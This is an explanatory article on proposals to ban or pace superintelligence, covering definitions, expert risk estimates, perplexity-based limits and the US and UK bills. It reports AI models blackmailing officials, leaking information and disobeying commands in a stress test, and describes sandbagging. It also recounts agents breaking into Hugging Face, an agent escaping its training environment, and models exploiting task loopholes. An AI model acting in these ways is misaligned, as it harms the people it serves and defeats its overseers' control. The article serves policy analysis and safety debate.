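# Banning superintelligence: what a ban would require, and whether world leaders could be informed in time to agree on one

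## What superintelligence is and why some people want it banned

Superintelligence, often shortened to ASI, is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. It does not exist yet, but several of the largest AI companies are trying to build it. Since 2023, a growing number of scientists, campaigners and legislators have asked governments to stop them. Some want a permanent ban, while others want one that lasts until researchers can show that superintelligence would be safe.

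### The basic terms

People who want a ban define superintelligence in different ways, which will matter to anyone drafting a law. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit behind the best-known call for a ban, means AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, according to its press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The campaign group ControlAI, in *Superintelligent AI*, instead defines it by power, as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". A chess program that beats every grandmaster meets none of these definitions, because it can only play chess.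 An AI that did better science than the best scientists and planned better than the best generals would meet the Future of Life Institute's definition, but whether it met ControlAI's would also depend on what people had connected it to.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In December 2026, frontier models include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Such models write most of the leading labs' code and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In February 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks of about half an hour. The two measures are not quite the same, but AI can clearly handle longer tasks than it could in February. In November 2026, AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis,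 which had been one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

Developers train such a model by having computers process enormous amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A single H100, a widely used AI chip, performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so it would need more than a century to do this alone. Companies use thousands of chips at once, which is why many proposals for a ban begin with chips and data centres.

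Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend. It can fail when the goal a developer writes down differs slightly from the one they had in mind. In one example from a House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026, researchers running a stress test gave AI models harmless business goals in a hypothetical company, and the models resorted to blackmailing officials, leaking sensitive information and disobeying commands.

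Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. The Lords briefing describes a passive route and an active one. In the passive route, people may stop overseeing a system because they trust it too much or because competitors who automate faster are winning. A bank's trading software, for example, might become too fast and complex for any employee to overrule. In the active route, the system itself may undermine its overseers, for instance by underperforming on tests to hide what it can do, which is known as sandbagging.

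### The argument for a ban

Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, and Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, make much the same case, Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, and Browne in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. Reduced to its premises, it runs:

1. Companies are trying to build superintelligence.
2. Nobody knows how to make it controllable.
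3. A superintelligence outside human control could disempower or kill everyone.
4. The first failure may be irreversible.
5. So nobody should build it until this changes.

Few people dispute that the companies intend to build superintelligence. Miotti quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling the firm "before anything else … a superintelligence research company". It is much less clear how soon they might succeed. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of its panel's forecasts fell far short of the lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Those forecasts are now dated, though. The panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. One of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved in 2026. By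 spring of that year, experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) had already raised their expectations of AI's impact, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

The claim about controllability rests on how AI models are trained. Engineers run a process that sets hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights, rather than writing a model's behaviour line by line, and nobody can inspect the result well enough to say why the model made a particular choice or how it would act in an unfamiliar situation. Scher and colleagues add that developers have failed at easier problems. Despite developers' best efforts, users can still craft inputs that get round a model's safeguards, and models still exploit loopholes in their tasks instead of doing the work. This is good evidence that present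 methods are unreliable, but weaker evidence that no reliable method will be found in time, a claim Scher and colleagues acknowledge they do not fully defend. Their opponents on this point expect alignment research to solve the problem, or would rather see a careful developer build superintelligence first.

People disagree most sharply over whether an uncontrolled superintelligence would be so deadly. Scher and colleagues suggest that the AI might kill people deliberately, for example to stop them building a rival AI, or as a side effect of pursuing some goal to which human survival is irrelevant. Both scenarios require an AI that has its own goals, pursues them persistently and can overcome resistance, though it need not be malicious. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the techniques behind modern AI, thinks such a catastrophe is vanishingly unlikely. The Lords briefing also cites a 2023 *Economist*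 article by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and others, "Fears about AI's existential risk are overdone". According to the briefing, experts disagreed about when, if ever, AI systems that actively undermine control will become a significant risk, but agreed that no current system could do so. Six months later, OpenAI agents broke into another company's platform during a security test.

Browne, who worked on nuclear weapons in government, compares them with superintelligence to explain why a failure might be permanent. A nuclear weapon cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down, yet the world has avoided nuclear disaster partly by luck. The comparison does not show that every failure of superintelligence would be permanent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as covering cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", as quoted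 in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026). The argument for a ban depends on the cases where regaining control is impossible. If people could recover from the early failures, even with great difficulty, they could learn from them, as they have with aircraft and reactors.

Someone could accept every premise about the danger and still reject a ban. Governments could instead license developers, strengthen defences first or build advanced AI in a joint international project. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Scher and colleagues write that bans are not usually the best way to handle dangerous technologies. They concede that theirs would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and open some paths to authoritarian abuse.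 They think having no ban would be worse, a judgement that depends heavily on the size of the risk.

### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

In a 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered that question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates. Knowing AI research does not make the respondents good forecasters, and they answered before most of the progress described above.

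Well-known individuals' estimates of the risk span nearly the whole range. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to under 0.01% for LeCun. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of alignment research, puts it at over 95%. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared computing's Turing Award with LeCun, give 20% and 10–20%. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gives 10–25%. They were estimating different outcomes, as some meant extinction and others permanent disempowerment, while Amodei meant something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization".

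Forecasters disagree widely about the risk from AI even when they are asked the same question. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which brought together 22 people who disagreed, the worried experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Experts and superforecasters are closer on harms far short of extinction. In a survey from May and June 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, both groups thought a major AI-driven harm event more likely than not by 2050.

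*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models answered the 2023 survey question. Because the models learned from human writing, their answers probably reflect the human debate more than they add new evidence.

Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe would be enough to justify a ban. They write that regulators of nuclear power and other industries require strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. So the case for a ban does not require believing that catastrophe is probable. The case looks much less one-sided at the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%, where the drawbacks of a ban weigh more heavily.

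### From a pause letter to bills in parliament

The demands have become stronger since 2023. Zvi Mowshowitz's short history in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* starts with an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March of that year. Its signatories wanted AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Two months later, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another American nonprofit. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and listed that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it did not propose a law.

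In their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding would lead to human extinction. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty to prevent such a system from being built.

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute launched its Statement on Superintelligence (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which would end only once scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and once the public strongly supports going ahead. They include Bengio and Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former Irish president Mary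 Robinson, and Prince Harry and Meghan. People who rarely campaign together also signed, such as Steve Bannon, once an adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The *Statement on Superintelligence* has drawn more than 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

The statement does not specify who would judge whether a consensus exists, or how much public support counts as strong. Its signatories also describe it differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The institute released a poll with the statement in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max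 Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", but the poll does not show that, because a person can want more regulation without opposing the development of superintelligence.

In March 2026 the same two conditions reappeared in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. National campaigns were also growing. ControlAI counts more than 125 British and more than 30 Canadian lawmakers as supporters, but they have backed different proposals. The Canadian version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* calls for Canada to negotiate an international prohibition, while the British version calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, which falls short of a ban. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has since introduced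 a bill drafted by ControlAI that would ban superintelligence, though the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that bills of this type very rarely pass.

On September 3, 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation to ban superintelligence permanently. He was the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). His proposal goes further than the Statement, whose signatories would lift their prohibition once both conditions were met. In November the movement turned to a nearer-term target, recursive self-improvement, with the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Recursive self-improvement means AI that can build better AI, and many campaigners expect it to be the quickest route to superintelligence.

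### What a ban would involve

Lawmakers would first have to define what they are banning in terms that apply before a superintelligence exists. Nobody knows which training run would produce one, and Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, likens carrying on to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so a limit on training compute would not be enough. Scher would also restrict research, though he admits that compliance looks hard to check. The United States and China, home to most frontier developers, would need to agree, then persuade or restrain everyone else. Each would want proof that the other was complying, which would require finding existing chips, tracking new ones from the factory and monitoring what they compute. The parties would also need to agree in advance how to respond to a country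 that cheats or refuses to join. None of this can start until enough politicians understand what they are being asked to prevent, and ControlAI believes most lawmakers have never heard of superintelligent AI. Miotti thinks they may have only a few years before better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips make a secret project too small to detect.

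## Choosing between a ban, a pause, a slower pace and licensing

A government worried about superintelligence can ban it, pause advanced AI development, slow that development down, or license the companies doing it. People use these terms loosely. For example, Lord Hunt calls for a moratorium in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, but he attaches the same two conditions as the Statement on Superintelligence, so his proposal is a conditional ban.

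| Course | What it forbids | When it ends | Who decides | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Developing superintelligence | Never, or once stated conditions are met | Legislatures and the parties to a treaty | Somebody builds it anyway |
| Pause | Developing more advanced AI for a time | On a set date, or after agreed work is done | Governments, or companies acting together | Work resumes with the safety problems unsolved |
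| Slower pace | Passing a capability limit without adequate safeguards | Limit by limit, as safeguards improve | Companies at first, then governments | Capability outruns the safeguards |
| Licensing | Training or releasing a model without permission | It has no end, as each new model needs approval | A regulator | The regulator approves a dangerous model |

The last column lists only safety failures. A ban could also fail by lasting too long, if nobody can agree on what would satisfy its conditions, and a regulator could fail by refusing harmless, useful models.

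Suppose a lab wants to train a model that is better at AI research than its current one but far from superintelligent. A pause would stop the training run. A pacing rule would let the run go ahead once the lab had shown it could monitor and control the new model. A licensing law would make the lab submit evidence and wait for a decision. A ban on superintelligence might not affect the run unless the law also covered precursors, meaning the resources, skills and research aims that bring superintelligence closer.

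### Proposals to slow down

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Six people wrote the proposal, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen, who both worked on the group's widely read 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. According to Axios' *First look*, they do not think people can prevent superintelligence for good, but they think it could arrive over a decade or so instead of in a single year. The United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown", under which several companies in several countries would scale up gradually. Labs would disclose "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders could check their work, but a country outside the deal could use these disclosures to copy the methods. Kokotajlo accepts that governments will probably not listen, but thinks it is worth recommending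 what would actually be good.

The best-known proposal came two months later from Dario Amodei, whose company is among those that would have to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. Amodei writes that AI progress had sped up drastically since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. His second reason is the July break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

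Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order. In one, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they could check whether the company was keeping its promises. In another, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such coordination difficult. In the third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He hopes to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, far less time than the AI Futures Project wants.

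In November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, labs would have to wait a set number of days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it for AI research, according to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. In late November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks, citing the same concern about self-improvement.

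The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's first essay within hours, which made some critics more suspicious. Trent (2026) wrote in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that the word "frontier" "functions like a moat", protecting the companies already in front. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf accepts that a commercial race makes harm more likely, but in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) he objects to the industry policing itself and notes that Anthropic is currently winning. Amodei's text gives them some support, since he presents it as an advantage of coordinated pacing that developers would not have to sacrifice their commercial position. These objections don't show that he is wrong about the danger, but they are a good reason for somebody else to set the pace.

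Whoever sets a slower pace needs something to measure. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would cap the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable, but a company could relabel its work to escape the cap. They admit that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but then a company could not use its remaining computers for safety research or to serve outside users. So they would exempt some safety research and some service to outside users, and count doubtful cases as capabilities work.

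### Perplexity as a speed limit

OpenAI would rather measure the models themselves. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on evolving limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Passing each limit would require proof of adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they give human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. Even with perfectly aligned AI, they write, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Supporters of a ban could make the same argument, but Altman and Brockman conclude that it is imperative to continue building smarter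 AI.

Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Suppose a passage has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product of these is 1/64, and its cube root is 1/4. Perplexity is one divided by that root, or 4, which means the model did as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called loss, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

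OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argues that most techniques in modern AI merely harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of text. If so, a single score for how well a model predicts text tracks that intelligence across labs, however much of the development work they automate. On OpenAI's scale, where lower is better, GPT-4o (2024) scored about 0.90. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, without knowing what they will be. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes this passage at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Developers would commit to stop at a given score until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pachocki's example of a milestone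 for continuing is a successor to today's monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that did not. They said that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped the closed environment in which it was being trained. They described the competitive disadvantage from that pause as real, and gave it as a reason for rules that bind everyone.

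Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but he thinks it makes a poor limit. Loss describes a model only as it stands after pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text. Labs then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks such as writing code, and much of a modern model's ability comes from this stage.

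OpenAI's models show that systems with nearly the same loss can differ widely in capability. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have losses between 0.902 and 0.904, but Faisal reports that they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, an overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, yet scores only 137. A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

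Kaplan also argues that labs could game the measure. A lab facing such a limit would want its model to score worse, and could arrange this without changing how well the model predicts. Suppose a model gives the word "superintelligence" a probability of 1/16. If it handles the word as a single token, its perplexity on that word is 16. If it splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, though the prediction is equally good. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a naive comparison would put them much nearer to any fixed limit. Scoring every model per character on the same text would prevent this manipulation, but a lab could still pretrain a smaller model and rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be less safe.

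In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, still improved 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier when perplexity was held fixed (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading labs' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a perplexity limit could at most cut the speed of progress by about half. The actual effect would probably be smaller, because labs would shift their effort to whatever the limit didn't restrict.

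A perplexity limit may also work better in some periods than in others. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) sees little difference between OpenAI's figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would therefore have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025. Pretraining has improved quickly since then, so a limit would constrain developers more now. Perplexity does at least reflect better algorithms, which a cap on training compute misses. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, far below outside estimates.

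Kaplan would combine three measures: a capability score after all training is finished, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the labs would check the results. These measures are closer than a loss curve to what people fear, but every part of the approach requires more judgement, so two labs might well accept the same measures and still disagree about whether a limit had been reached.

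### Licensing and liability

Under a licensing law, a regulator would settle that disagreement. A company would apply for permission to train or release a frontier model and show evidence that it was safe, much as a drug company does before selling a medicine. The regulator could refuse, but it could also approve superintelligence if the developer made a good enough case. Licensing therefore depends on tests that can tell a safe model from a dangerous one, and supporters of a ban doubt that such tests exist for anything much smarter than its examiners.

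The risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators in Amodei's outline would supply much of what a licensing body needs. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as wanting federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees with that approach, but considers even the best standards Anthropic sets for itself "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. On this view, a regulator that copied the best current practice would license systems that nobody should build.

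The Future of Life Institute wants binding regulation as well as its proposed prohibition. In September 2026, its policy director called for independent, binding oversight of AI and said that private companies cannot be trusted to police themselves (Brakel 2026, *We must pressure AI companies*). He wants countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement now, until research has made it safe, and to invest in hardware that could verify a later agreement between the United States and China. These demands could be part of a licensing law, with safe self-improvement as one condition for a permit, and meeting them would also help prepare for a ban.

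Brakel's firmest demand is that governments "absolutely must not" shield AI companies from liability, the duty to pay for harm one causes, in return for accepting inspectors. Amodei also rejects such a trade and thinks that complying with an AI law should not by itself protect a company in court. He would make companies pay when they fail to take reasonable care, so a victim would still have to show that the company was at fault. That could be difficult when even the developer cannot explain why its model acted as it did.

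Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harms it could pay for without going bankrupt. It does much less to prevent the largest harms, because a bankrupt company cannot compensate a whole country, and lawsuits would be impossible after human extinction. Amodei and Mowshowitz both conclude that liability must supplement regulation.

### Objections to a ban

Amodei also represents the most influential opposition to a ban. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are great and that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. So he shares much of the campaigners' fear and differs from them mainly on whether careful engineering can reduce the risk enough.

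The benefits Amodei has in mind are largely medical. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Hunt answers that Britain can let beneficial applications flourish while restricting only the most powerful and dangerous models. This is a good answer if narrower tools and today's general models can do most of the medical work, but it is weaker if the cures depend on a general model better than any scientist, which is close to what a ban would forbid. A conditional ban would only postpone those cures, but people who are already ill may not live to see them. A slower pace would also delay cures, though by less, and Amodei evidently thinks a delay of a year or two is acceptable.

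Other critics worry about what governments would do with the power to enforce a ban. In *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, an online companion to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares respond that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technologies and that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. Their treaty would also bind governments, so no state could take over a project it had closed down. They also argue that enforcement need not intrude on ordinary people, because training a cutting-edge model still takes a very large number of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. But they suggest that a consumer laptop might be enough in ten years if chips and algorithms keep improving. A ban would then need much closer surveillance, unless governments had limited those improvements early. Limits on research would affect universities and publishing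 more than a rule about data centres would.

The leading companies might also gain from regulation that keeps newcomers out. This is a stronger objection to pacing and licensing than to a ban. Relative to its size, a giant company pays less for a licence than a start-up does, and a common limit on the pace of development could keep the current leaders ahead. A ban would stop them from building the superintelligence they are competing to develop, although they would keep their large businesses in the AI that remained legal.

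Another objection is that a ban would hold back only those who obey it. If the most careful developers stop, a less careful company or an authoritarian government may build superintelligence first. Supporters reply that they are asking for an agreement that binds all the leading powers. Hunt adds that a state racing ahead could lose control of its own military systems, so no nation has an interest in the race. He cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98% of the world's nations have ratified, though he admits that such treaties are imperfect. Whether inspectors could detect violations is a separate technical question. The objection is strongest when a country acts alone, and in that case it also applies to slowing down. Amodei replies, in Mowshowitz's summary, that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain it. Such a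 lead could allow for a slowdown of months, perhaps longer, but not an indefinite ban.

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* describes one school of thought that regards AI as a "normal technology" like the printing press or the internet, to which society will have time to adapt with conventional policy. On that view, a law against superintelligence would be premature, and its drafters could not say exactly what they were forbidding. Hunt replies that Britain has regulated powerful technologies before they fully materialised, as with its standards for in vitro fertilisation in the 1990s. This example gives him little support, because the first baby conceived by IVF was born in England in 1978, so Parliament could see what it was regulating. A better reply is that the leading companies now treat superintelligence as near enough to need limits of its own. The problem of definition is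 harder to dismiss, but pacing has the same problem, as the dispute over perplexity shows.

The remaining objection is that safety researchers need stronger models to study. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If development had stopped at GPT-4, researchers could not have examined the failures that appear in stronger models, and stopping today might likewise keep them from examining failures that would appear in future ones.

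But Amodei also describes current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and researchers could keep studying them during a halt. His argument against pausing in 2023 is therefore now partly an argument for pausing. The disagreement is over whether lessons from today's models would apply to much more capable ones. Pachocki expects the main methods of checking alignment to degrade further as models get better at predicting text, and expects models to become more aware that they are being tested. If he is right, researchers may need to study the stronger models to learn how to check them, and would have to do so with worse methods than they have today.

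## Writing a ban into national law

A law against superintelligence must forbid something nobody has built, and do so clearly enough for an engineer to know beforehand whether a project is legal. The law could define banned systems by a capability, such as the ability to overthrow a government. This is close to what people fear, but a regulator may have no safe way to test for it, and could only test a system after it was built. The law could instead use a measurable proxy, such as training compute. An inspector can check a proxy before the system is finished, but it may cover harmless systems and miss dangerous ones.

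Two bills from September 2026, one in the US Congress and one in the British Parliament, rely mainly on capabilities but also regulate computing power. Both also restrict precursors to superintelligence, and those restrictions would affect companies much sooner than the ban itself.

### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3 and introduced it on September 23. They seem to have narrowed its definition of superintelligence in between. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" over a broad range of tasks, and systems that could easily be modified to do so. The bill itself covers systems that beat human performance in most domains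 or tasks, according to The Next Web's *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (2026). It would therefore not cover a model that only equalled people at many tasks, as the summary's definition would have.

A system also counts as superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, which in the early summary included overthrowing or undermining the US government. Meeting either part of the definition is enough, so an AI that could design and release a lethal enough virus might qualify even if it was poor at most other things.

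The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, using training compute of 10²⁵ or more operations as a proxy. Ten thousand H100 chips would reach that threshold in about twelve days, so the pause would cover training runs well below the largest. It would still miss some capable models, such as DeepSeek-R1, whose training compute fell below half the threshold.

The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. This would give the AI industry a reason to want the department running quickly. It would also mean a president or Congress could prolong the pause by leaving the department understaffed.

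The bill would forbid six traits, called precursor characteristics, because each "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical reading of the text. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, and using it only inside the company would count as deploying it. The first trait is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to hack into computers. The list also includes the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

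The new department would have cabinet rank and an advisory board of AI experts. It would monitor frontier models throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies would have to submit plans before developing advanced AI and get approval before releasing it to the public. They would also need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems, so much of the bill would work as a licensing law once the pause ended.

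Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, similar to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves a company or takes away its right to do business. Reason points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

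The bill would make it American policy to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, through international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls. The AI department would work with the State Department on those agreements. But the pause at home would not depend on them, and Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, had objected to this.

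### The British bill

ControlAI wrote the British bill with support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. ControlAI's May 2026 draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, contains the detailed provisions. ControlAI published the proposed law on September 7, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reported, and Alex Sobel introduced it the next day. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes the definition in the introduced bill, which matches the May draft's except that it has "capability" instead of "capabilities". Both texts also have the same main parts, which are new crimes, controls on precursors and a duty to seek a worldwide ban. They could still differ in details such as the size of the fines.

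Under the definition, an AI system is a superintelligence if it can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition doesn't mention intelligence, so a prosecutor would not have to compare the system with human beings, which is the hardest part of applying the American definition. But the prosecutor would have to prove what the system could do to an army it had never attacked. Nobody could test that on a real army, so the court would have to rely on simulations and expert opinion.

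This definition might also cover some weapons that few people would call superintelligent, such as an adaptive cyberweapon that could only disable military communications. The ban binds the Crown, so it would also stop the British state from building such a weapon.

#### Precursors

Under the draft, the Home Secretary would have to regulate three kinds of precursor.

- **Precursor resources** are measurable inputs to superintelligence. The draft names compute. Designated suppliers, such as large cloud companies, would keep a register of their customers, how much computing each one received and, where known, what for. Every supplier would have to report suspected offences. The draft sets no limit in FLOP, so this is a rule about monitoring.
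- **Precursor skills** are abilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence. The draft names hacking, manipulating people into doing serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technologies such as weapons. A system has one of these skills only if it can exercise it without meaningful human direction.
- **Precursor accelerants** are research aims that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. The draft names automated AI research and bans it outright.

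The Home Secretary would also prescribe precautions to stop AI systems from getting materially better at the listed skills. For instance, developers might have to filter their training data or avoid rewarding a model for manipulative behaviour.

Much of this would have no effect until the Home Secretary had made the regulations. The act would come into force three months after becoming law, but the ban on automated research would not forbid anything until regulations named that research as an accelerant. The draft requires the Home Secretary to make these regulations but sets no deadline, so a reluctant minister could delay. The section on fines for ignoring the precautions also mistakenly refers to section 13(7), which is about reviewing a risk assessment, instead of section 13(9), which contains the offence.

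#### Intent and recklessness

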